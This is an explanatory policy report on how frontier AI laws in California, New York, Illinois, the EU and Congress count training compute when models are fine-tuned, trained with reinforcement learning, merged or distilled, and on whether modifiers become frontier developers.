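# How Frontier AI Laws Count Fine-Tuning, Distillation and Other Changes to Existing Models

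## Training compute and the ways a model is changed after training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union use it to decide which models are subject to safety and transparency duties. A company that trains a model with more operations than the legal threshold must, for instance, publish information about the model and report serious incidents. A company that stays below the threshold has lighter duties or none. The threshold is fairly easy to apply when one company trains a model from scratch. But many companies take an existing model, often somebody else's, and train it further, which raises the questions of which operations to count and who is responsible for the total.

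A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a language model takes in text as tokens, which are fragments roughly the length of a short word, and predicts the next one. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They measure the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers that computers store with a decimal point. FLOP counts total operations. People often confuse it with FLOPS or FLOP/s, which chip makers use for operations per second, but none of these laws sets a limit on speed.

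### The laws and their lines

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its training compute threshold is 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) has the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and later an overhaul that aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as a near copy of California's, which matches the text the New York State Senate publishes. The EU has two thresholds.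 The AI Act itself sets the upper one at 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one at 10^23. The guidelines also contain a separate test, a third of the original compute, for companies that modify another company's model. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

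| Law | Line, in total operations | Name for a model above it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 | frontier model | signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, lower tier | more than 10^23 (indicative, from the guidelines) | general-purpose AI model | guidelines of 18 July 2025; duties since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | more than 10^25 (a presumption in the Act) | general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
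| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | frontier model | signed December 2025; overhauled March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Training compute alone does not determine whether a law applies. California's SB 53 covers only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

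In Europe, the 10^23 FLOP threshold is a rule of thumb for models that generate language or turn text into images or video, and it has exceptions in both directions. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but falls outside because it can only transcribe speech. The 10^25 threshold is a presumption that a provider can try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. Sexton (2026) points out in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that California and New York have no such explicit power.

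Few developers publish their training compute, so the number of models above these thresholds is uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier laws, used estimates by the research group Epoch AI and found three models above 10^26 as of May 2026, with about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Sexton, who also relied on Epoch AI, counted at least thirty above 10^25 by June 2025. These counts conflict, so neither should be treated as precise. On either count, though, the American threshold covers a handful of models and the upper European threshold covers several times as many. The gap may narrow, as Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 and 357 above 10^25 by 2030.

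### Why lawmakers count operations

Regulators want to know what a model can do and how dangerous that is, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute can be estimated in advance because a developer has to reserve thousands of chips, often for months, and so knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated that developers can typically tell one to three weeks before the final pre-training run whether a model will exceed a threshold. Relying on this, the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large run starts and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations.

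California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a person can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply, how complicated it is to determine whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of operations meets these criteria fairly well, but a test score does badly on the first because it can't be measured until the model exists.

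Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Erben and colleagues show that, across 231 language models, larger training runs go with better text prediction, although the link is weaker for particular skills and for training after the first large run. Because compute is expensive, a threshold set in FLOP mostly applies to companies with the resources to comply.

The official documents treat compute only as a stand-in. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and leaves open the use of other criteria. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, described thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary" and urged policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

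### Estimating the count

For most large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N FLOP. The backward pass calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and which way to adjust it, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N FLOP. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

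"Active" matters because some models do not use all their parameters at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and only those few count towards N. Such a model can therefore have a huge number of parameters but take a fairly modest amount of compute to train.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the text, but the omission is small for ordinary training runs. Erben and colleagues tested it on the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation.

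A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours, at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, uses about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. That allowance is modest, given that Erben and colleagues found the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both estimates were possible.

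### What a developer or a stranger can change

The long first run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of text, is pre-training. Everything below happens afterwards.

Continued pre-training trains the model in the same way on new text, such as a large collection in a language that was scarce in the original training data. The same formula applies. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on another trillion tokens takes 3×10^24 FLOP.

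Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or more specialised set of data, such as questions paired with good answers, or one hospital group's records. It usually takes little compute compared with pre-training. In what they call an educated guess, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of the largest Llama 3 model took 3.5×10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A modifier can also freeze part of the model and adjust only the rest, which reduces the compute for each frozen parameter from about six operations per token to about four.

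In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task (a maths problem, a piece of code), a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. Generating the attempts also takes compute, so an estimate that covers only the parameter updates can be far too low. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Reinforcement learning now uses a significant amount of compute in language models too. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training made up around 20% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which was more than they would have expected a year earlier.

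Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one new set, often by simple averaging. Developers merge successive snapshots from a single training run, and also models trained on quite different data. Merging needs hardly any training, and the averaging itself takes almost no compute. Practically all the compute behind a merged model was used in the earlier runs that produced the source models, which makes merging awkward for any law that counts operations.

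Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains similar abilities. In the simplest version, the teacher generates answers to many questions and the student trains on them. In a more detailed version, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. Unlike fine-tuning or merging, distillation need not reuse any of the teacher's weights, so the student can be a new and much smaller model. The student's own training run then includes none of the operations used to train the teacher.

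Which of these changes an outsider can make depends largely on access to the weights. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes them. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it, fine-tune it, train it with reinforcement learning or merge it with another model. The original developer may not find out, and can't recall the copies. The licence may forbid some uses, but a licence that qualifies as free and open-source under the AI Act lets anyone modify and redistribute the model. They may even distribute their version on proprietary terms, as long as they meet conditions such as crediting the original developer.

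If a developer keeps a model's weights to itself, outsiders can still fine-tune the model if the developer sells fine-tuning as an online service. The customer supplies the data, and the training runs on the developer's machines. This makes it less clear who has modified the model, and the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding. Distillation from written answers requires only enough of the teacher model's output, not its weights.

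### Two models and four cases

Two imaginary models, with round numbers, make it possible to compare the laws on the same facts.

Model A has 500 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 6×10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Model A by itself is therefore above both European thresholds and below the American one. Suppose its developer has published the weights. Four things might then happen to the model.

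| Case | Who changes model A | Compute added | A's original compute plus additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | another company, by fine-tuning | 10^22 | barely above 6×10^25 |
| 2 | another company, by reinforcement learning | 5×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |
| 3 | A's own developer, by the same reinforcement learning | 5×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |
| 4 | three other companies, each building on the last one's version | 1.5×10^25 each | 7.5×10^25, then 9×10^25, then 1.05×10^26 |

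Case 1 is the everyday one. If the company updates every active parameter, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on about 3.3 billion tokens, and is one six-thousandth of the compute A's developer used. In case 2, at the other extreme, the newcomer uses five-sixths as much compute as the original developer did. Reinforcement learning then makes up 45% of the combined total, more than twice the post-training share that Erben and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1. Case 3 differs from case 2 only in who does the work. In case 4, each company adds a quarter of A's original compute, and the total passes 10^26 FLOP only when the last company adds its share.

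The totals in cases 2 to 4 are only 5% or 10% above 10^26, well within the error of either estimation method, so a real company could in good faith estimate a total above or below the threshold. The comparison treats the figures as exact.

Model T is larger, with 1 trillion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Training it takes about 2×10^26 FLOP, so it exceeds every threshold in the table before any modification. It serves as a base model for companies that build on a model already above 10^26 FLOP, and as the teacher in distillation.

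## What California's law adds together when it measures a model

Cases 2 to 4 exceed 10^26 FLOP only if the total includes both model A's original training and the later work. One sentence in the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 requires counting both. Legislators in New York and Illinois have since copied that sentence almost word for word.

The first paragraph of subdivision (i) of section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Under the second paragraph, that count "shall include" the computing for "the original training run" and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The wording is identical in AGORA's copy of the enacted bill and in the codified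 section on the legal database Counsel Stack.

### The threshold and the original run

The total must be greater than 10^26 operations. Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't get under the threshold by switching number formats. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips can usually do the 8-bit kind faster and more cheaply. SB 53 prescribes no method of estimation and has no equivalent of the European Commission's 30% tolerance, so a developer whose estimate comes out at 9.5×10^25 has to decide for itself how sure it is of that figure.

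The word "shall" means that a developer must count the listed items. Lawyers usually read "include" as introducing a list that may be incomplete, and the drafters wrote "means" elsewhere in the same section when they wanted a closed definition. Other computing might therefore belong in the total if the model can fairly be described as "trained using" it. The text leaves at least two large items in doubt.

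Failed runs are one unclear case. Suppose the developer of model A had spent 5×10^25 operations on a first attempt, abandoned it, and started again from fresh random parameters. The total would be 1.1×10^26 operations with the failed attempt and 6×10^25 without it. Leaving it out seems the better reading, because nothing from the abandoned run survives in model A's weights and the law refers to "the original training run" in the singular. But if a run crashes and the developer restarts from a saved snapshot, the operations before the snapshot should count, because they shaped the final weights. It is harder to say whether to count the small trial runs developers use to choose settings for the big one, because these influence the model only through the developer's decisions.

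The other is synthetic data, which is text that one model generates for training another. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations. If a model the size of T had written half of model A's 20 trillion training tokens, that would have taken 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2×10^25 operations, a third as many as training model A. SB 53's definition doesn't settle whether these operations count. It covers computing "for" the original run, which arguably includes generating the training text. But generating text adjusts none of model A's parameters, and the developer could have bought the text or found it on the web instead.

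The argument for counting the computing used for generation is much stronger for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts are part of the training procedure and can take up most of the computing, as they did with AlphaGo Zero.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications"

SB 53 sets no minimum size for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that go into the count. The word "other" in "other material modifications" makes it unclear whether fine-tuning counts only when it is itself material, or always counts, with the materiality test applying only to unlisted changes. This rarely affects the result, because a trivial round of fine-tuning adds few operations. The 10^22 operations in case 1 move model A's total from 6×10^25 to 6.001×10^25.

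SB 53 does not define "material." A developer could measure it by how much compute a change required or by how differently the model behaves afterwards, and the two measures can give opposite answers. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, may take very little compute but make the model much more dangerous. Even if such a change counted as material, it would add almost nothing to the total, because the law counts only computing operations. Whether a change is material therefore matters only when the change uses a lot of compute and doesn't already fall under fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

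SB 53 doesn't mention continued pre-training by name. One could call it fine-tuning in a broad sense, but fine-tuning suggests a smaller or more specialised set of data than a trillion tokens of new general text. If it isn't fine-tuning, it is surely a material modification, so it counts either way.

The law also uses "modification" and "modified" elsewhere for other purposes. A large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its published safety framework must publish the new version within 30 days. A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model requires a new transparency report, and large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a model has been substantially modified. Neither provision specifies which modifications count toward the compute total.

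No California agency can settle the matter by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, records that an earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, and only the Legislature can turn those into law. The analysis does not explain what "material" means, as its summary of the frontier model definition gives the 10^26 threshold but omits the sentence about modifications.

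### "A preceding foundation model"

The definition's final phrase refers to "a preceding foundation model", which can be below 10^26 operations, like model A. The phrase doesn't require the same company to have built that earlier model. A separate definition of "frontier developer" helps determine who "the developer" is and whether a newcomer takes on legal duties.

SB 53 refers to the preceding model and the original training run in the singular, which makes it hard to apply to merged models. Suppose a company averages the weights of two models, each of which took 6×10^25 operations to train. The merged model then has two preceding models and two original runs. Adding both runs gives 1.2×10^26 operations, while counting only one gives 6×10^25. Both runs contributed to the final weights, which favours adding them. But SB 53 describes each model as having only one immediate predecessor, and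 its drafters probably did not have merging in mind.

A model can cross the threshold after release. The phrase "any subsequent" has no time limit, and nothing in the definition stops the count when a developer publishes the weights or starts selling access. Answering users' questions doesn't add to the count because it isn't training, but if the developer later trains the model on records of that use, that training counts.

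It is less clear which versions of a model cross the threshold. In case 3, the developer of model A releases it after 6×10^25 operations and later brings the total to 1.1×10^26 with reinforcement learning. The new version is a frontier model. Copies of the old version, which other people may have downloaded months before, still have weights that took 6×10^25 operations to produce, so the sensible reading is that they stay outside the definition. SB 53 doesn't say this explicitly, and its phrase "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" suggests that the drafters sometimes thought of several versions as one model.

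### SB 1047's separate line for fine-tuning

The same legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which set separate compute thresholds for training a model and for fine-tuning one. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In the later text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, a "covered model" was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, gives the same fine-tuning threshold without the cost test, so legislators added the $10 million later. A state agency could have changed both compute thresholds from 2027.

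The cost tests tied the bill's coverage to the price of computing. The main threshold of $100 million and 10^26 operations works out to 10^18 operations per dollar, and the fine-tuning threshold works out to 3×10^18. Once a dollar bought more operations than the figure for a given threshold, a run just over that threshold's compute limit would have cost too little to qualify. SB 53 has no cost test, so falling prices make its threshold easier to reach and never exempt anyone.

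A copy below the fine-tuning line was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone who fine-tuned beyond the line became a developer too, with duties of their own. The drafting had flaws. A copy fine-tuned with exactly 3×10^25 operations was both a derivative and a covered model. On a literal reading, the later text also applied the $10 million test to fine-tuned derivatives, so a copy fine-tuned for less than that was neither. Legislators almost certainly did not mean to leave out such copies, since they are the usual case.

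SB 53 adds the operations used in fine-tuning to those used to train the base model, whereas SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, so the two cover different models. Under SB 53, the amount of fine-tuning that takes a model over 10^26 operations depends on the base model's total. Model A is 4×10^25 operations below the threshold, while a base model at 9.9×10^25 is only 10^24 below it. Model T is already at 2×10^26, so any fine-tuned copy is above the threshold, even if the fine-tuning used only 10^22 operations, about one part in 20,000 of the total. Such a copy would be excluded only if the fine-tuning made it so narrow that it no longer qualified as a foundation model. Under SB 1047, it would not have become a covered model in its own right, because 10^22 operations is below that bill's threshold for fine-tuning.

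SB 1047 had the opposite weakness. Its fine-tuning threshold applied only when the base model was already covered, so it would not have applied to a company that added 5×10^25 operations to model A, which was below 10^26. The bill also had no provision for adding those operations to the ones used in the original training, so the company could have argued that neither stage qualified. SB 53 closes that gap by counting both stages together.

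The two methods also require different information. To apply SB 1047's fine-tuning line, a modifier needed its own compute records and had to know whether the base model was covered. To calculate a sum, it needs the base model's training compute, which few developers publish. Anyone who downloads model A's weights can work out its number of active parameters, but estimating its training compute also requires the number of tokens the developer trained it on, which the weights don't reveal.

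### Copies in New York, Illinois and Congress

New York adopted California's sum when it overhauled the RAISE Act. The governor signed the overhaul on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The overhaul replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains, and dropped an earlier clause on distillation. In the New York State Senate's published text, the definition of a frontier model repeats both of California's paragraphs, including "shall include" and "material modifications", and changes only the internal cross-references. New York also left "material" undefined. However, a section of its law on rulemaking authority may let the state's financial regulator clarify terms,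 which no agency in California can do.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It is now Public Act 104-0538, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it uses the "same core regulatory template" as the laws of California and New York, which is accurate for the compute count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines the two paragraphs into one definition and keeps the list of modifications unchanged. Its definition of a frontier developer is shorter than California's, which could matter for those who modify models but doesn't affect how anyone counts a model's compute.

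Illinois legislators had an alternative to copying California's wording. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of compute, and has no sentence about later modifications. Under that definition, a company could at least argue that only the first training run counts.

The wording has shifted twice in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification" that "the developer of such model applies to such model". This suits a company that keeps training its own model but fits a newcomer badly, because a newcomer is not obviously the developer of the model it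 started from, and the draft doesn't mention a preceding model.

A narrower bill followed on 23 July. The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the same framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores California's closing words, "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but keeps "substantial" from the June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced.

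| Text | How the list begins | Unlisted changes that count | Whose changes, and to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "shall include" | "other material modifications" | "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | same | same | same |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | same | same | same |
| Great American AI Act, draft of 2 June 2026 | "including" | "other substantial modification" | "the developer of such model applies to such model" |
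| FRONTIER Act, text of 22 July 2026 | "includes" | "other substantial modification" | "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" |

The FRONTIER Act uses "material modification" for changes to a company's safety framework and "substantial modification" for changes to a model, whereas California uses "material" for both. The difference is more than wording, because the federal bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature. The June draft has the same definition.

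That definition makes sense as a trigger for new paperwork, but it works poorly in a compute count. It covers releasing weights, which involves no training. It doesn't cover continued pre-training, which involves a great deal, because that changes the model and not how the company deploys it. To be counted, continued pre-training would have to qualify as fine-tuning or fall under the open-ended word "includes". The definition is also circular, since it applies to changes "with respect to a frontier model", while the count is supposed to determine whether a model is a frontier model.

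Regulators could fix some of this. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026). It also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it.

### The four cases under California's count

This table shows the results of adding each model's compute as SB 53 directs, but not who would owe any duties. Model T appears twice at the end to show the result when the base model is already above the threshold. The last column counts reinforcement learning as fine-tuning, which SB 1047's broad definition ("exposing it to additional data") probably allows.

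| Case | Total under SB 53 | Frontier model? | SB 1047's fine-tuning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: another company fine-tunes A | 6.001×10^25 | no | does not apply, A is below 10^26 |
| 2: another company trains A with reinforcement learning | 1.1×10^26 | yes, on the better reading | does not apply |
| 3: A's own developer does the same | 1.1×10^26 | yes | does not apply |
| 4: three companies in a row | 7.5×10^25, 9×10^25, 1.05×10^26 | only the third version | does not apply |
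| Another company fine-tunes T with 10^22 | just over 2×10^26 | yes | below the line |
| Another company fine-tunes T with 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 | yes | above the line, if the cost exceeds $10 million |

Case 1 is easy, because 10^22 operations fall far short of the missing 4×10^25 under any plausible reading of "material" or "include". Case 3 is nearly as easy, because one developer did all the work, the law lists reinforcement learning, and even the June draft in Congress would count it.

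Case 4 depends on how far back the count goes. The third company starts from the second company's version, which is itself a modification of a modification. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" and "any subsequent" changes, which most naturally means everything back to model A's first run. If the third company added its own 1.5×10^25 only to the second company's 1.5×10^25, the total would be 3×10^25, which leaves out the earlier training that produced most of the model.

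Only case 2 has a real textual argument on each side. If "the developer" means whoever made the modified model, the newcomer's reinforcement learning counts, and so does model A's original run, no matter who carried it out. If "the developer" means only the company behind model A, the newcomer's work doesn't count and the total stays at 6×10^25, even though 1.1×10^26 operations went into the weights. The wider reading fits the words "a preceding foundation model" better, and it avoids giving identical weights a different legal status depending on who trained them. On that reading, the model in case 2 is a frontier model. The company that finished it may still not be a frontier developer, because subdivision (h) of the same section sets a separate test based on how much computing the company itself has used or intends to use.

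## Whether a company that fine-tunes another's model becomes a frontier developer

SB 53 places its duties on developers, not models, so the newcomer in case 2 has no duties for its frontier model unless it is also a frontier developer. The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". It must also be a model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications for a frontier model, more than 10^26 operations.

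That condition has two possible readings. On the own-compute reading, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. On the inherited-compute reading, a modifier (a company that changes a base model made by someone else) also counts the operations that others used on the base model. Both readings give the same result for a company that trains a model from scratch. But if a company downloads model T and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations, its total is 10^22 on the own-compute reading and just over 2×10^26 on the inherited-compute reading.

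### Airbnb and Qwen

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argued that SB 53 might cover companies far from its intended targets. Justin Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, published the article on the legal site Lawfare about three weeks before the law took effect. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model's compute total includes its original training as well as any later fine-tuning.
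2. So when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, the new version's total includes everything the original developer spent.
3. If the base model was already above 10^26 operations, the new version is too, however light the fine-tuning.
4. SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train a frontier model.
5. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, it might therefore "technically qualify as a frontier developer".

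Steps 1 and 2 are right on the better reading of the frontier model definition. The arithmetic in step 3 is right, but nobody outside Alibaba can be sure that it applies to Qwen, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed Qwen's training compute. Step 4 is slightly wrong, since frontier developers with less revenue also have duties, though lighter ones. The main gap is between steps 4 and 5. Training a frontier model satisfies only half of the definition of a frontier developer, and Curl doesn't discuss the other half, the condition about what "the person has used".

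Curl also worried that if modifiers don't inherit the base model's compute, companies such as Cursor (coding tools), Harvey (legal software) and Character.AI (chatbot companions) could fine-tune open-weight models and offer products at or near the frontier with little oversight. Curl called this a way to "circumvent" the law, but many companies would end up outside it without trying to evade it, because fine-tuning somebody else's model is much cheaper than training a new one.

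### Whose computing counts

The grammar favours counting only the computing a company used itself. The subject of "has used" is "the person", and a company that downloads finished weights hasn't used the computing that produced them, just as someone who buys a car hasn't used the electricity that ran the factory.

The inherited-compute reading, which lets a modifier count earlier developers' operations as well as its own, would also leave the condition with little effect. A frontier model is by definition trained with more than 10^26 operations, so anyone who had trained one would meet the condition automatically, and the Legislature could have ended the definition at the words "a frontier model". Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

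This argument isn't conclusive. The definition also covers people who have only started training a model, when the training may not yet have used 10^26 operations. The words "intends to use" address that case by counting the planned total, so the condition has some purpose on either reading. But on the inherited-compute reading, "has used" has no purpose, except perhaps to complete the phrase.

The best textual argument for inherited compute starts from the developer definition, which borrows the "technical specifications" of the frontier model definition. Those specifications arguably include the counting rule as well as the number 10^26. If they do, a modifier calculating the computing it has used "to train the frontier model" would have to include the original training run, whoever carried it out, because the counting rule includes that run in the total. The rule also covers changes that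 a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", so the drafters evidently knew that a developer might start from an existing model. Section 5 of the act also requires courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes.

None of these arguments overcomes the statute's use of the word "person". The counting rule settles which stages of training count, and a court can apply it in full while counting only a company's own compute. A developer that trained a model and later fine-tuned it would add the compute from both stages. Liberal interpretation doesn't clearly favor counting another company's compute either, because the law's purposes support both readings. The Legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also found that models from such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional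 legislation may be needed" if they do. The Legislature seems to have decided to leave some gaps for later legislation.

### The bill's history and the lawyers' summaries

The legislative history also supports the own-compute reading. In July 2025, the bill had a single category of "large developer", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised as a person who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. That summary has no separate condition about the person's own use of compute. The condition appears in the committee's September analysis, written after amendments had divided developers into two tiers.

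Committee staff explained the new definition as requiring both past or planned training of a frontier model and "access to the level of compute required". Access is a looser test than use, because a cloud company with enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations has access to that much computing even if it uses only 10^22 to fine-tune model T. But both tests concern the company's own resources, so downloading a model that someone else trained satisfies neither. Committee analyses aren't law, though California courts consult them when a statute is ambiguous.

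The same document contains a letter from three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. They complained that the bill ignored downstream developers, who often fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk. They asked for it to state that a frontier developer's duties don't extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted law doesn't say this. The groups evidently didn't think the bill already dealt with companies that modify others' models, but they were lobbying for changes, not offering a legal interpretation.

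Their letter also quoted a warning from the governor's working group that company-level tests could bring in "massive, established companies in other industries" that are only trying out AI. The warning closely resembles Curl's Airbnb example and was in the committee's analysis before the bill became law. Such companies easily meet the $500 million test, but the condition about the person's own computing keeps them out.

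Law firms' summaries mostly don't address this question. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes frontier developers as those who have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, which fits either reading. Davis Wright Tremaine comes closer to an answer in its advice on New York's law, which has the same definition. The firm suggests that a company check whether "its current training of Frontier Models exceeds or is intended to exceed" the threshold, so it measures the company's own training. It adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, but it doesn't directly address fine-tuning, which goes further than any of those activities.

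The own-compute reading is therefore stronger, and under it Airbnb could fine-tune Qwen without becoming a frontier developer. But that reading isn't certain. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so that office's view of the definition matters a good deal in practice, though a court would make the final decision. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer (Ziosi 2026), still listed "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices facing California in November 2026.

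### How the other American texts define the developer

New York kept California's condition, but the FRONTIER Act in Congress drops it. The table includes two superseded versions to show what the drafters changed.

| Text | Who is covered | Test for a "large" developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | a person who trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations | none in the July 8 text |
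| SB 53, as enacted | a person who trained a frontier model, if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing | revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York, 2025 version | a person who trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models | no separate tier |
| New York, as amended | same as California's enacted text | same |
| Illinois | a shorter definition than California's | revenue above $500 million |
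| FRONTIER Act, text of 22 July 2026 | an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had the plainest test of a company's own resources. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a large developer had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. At the rate of 10^18 operations per dollar implied by SB 1047's main threshold, fine-tuning model T with 10^22 operations would cost about $10,000, so a company that did only that would clearly not have been a large developer.

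The amended New York law repeats California's condition word for word apart from a cross-reference, so the argument for the own-compute reading applies there too. But in the text from the New York State Senate, the definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", and SB 53's own list of definitions has nothing similar. This could matter when related companies share the work. Suppose one subsidiary trains model A with 6×10^25 operations and a sister company adds 5×10^25. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but has no matching rule for their compute, so on a literal reading neither subsidiary is a frontier developer in California. A court might still combine their compute, but it would find little support in the definition. In New York, the two subsidiaries could count as one person. So might independent companies that plan a model together, but not a modifier that downloads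 weights from a developer it has never dealt with.

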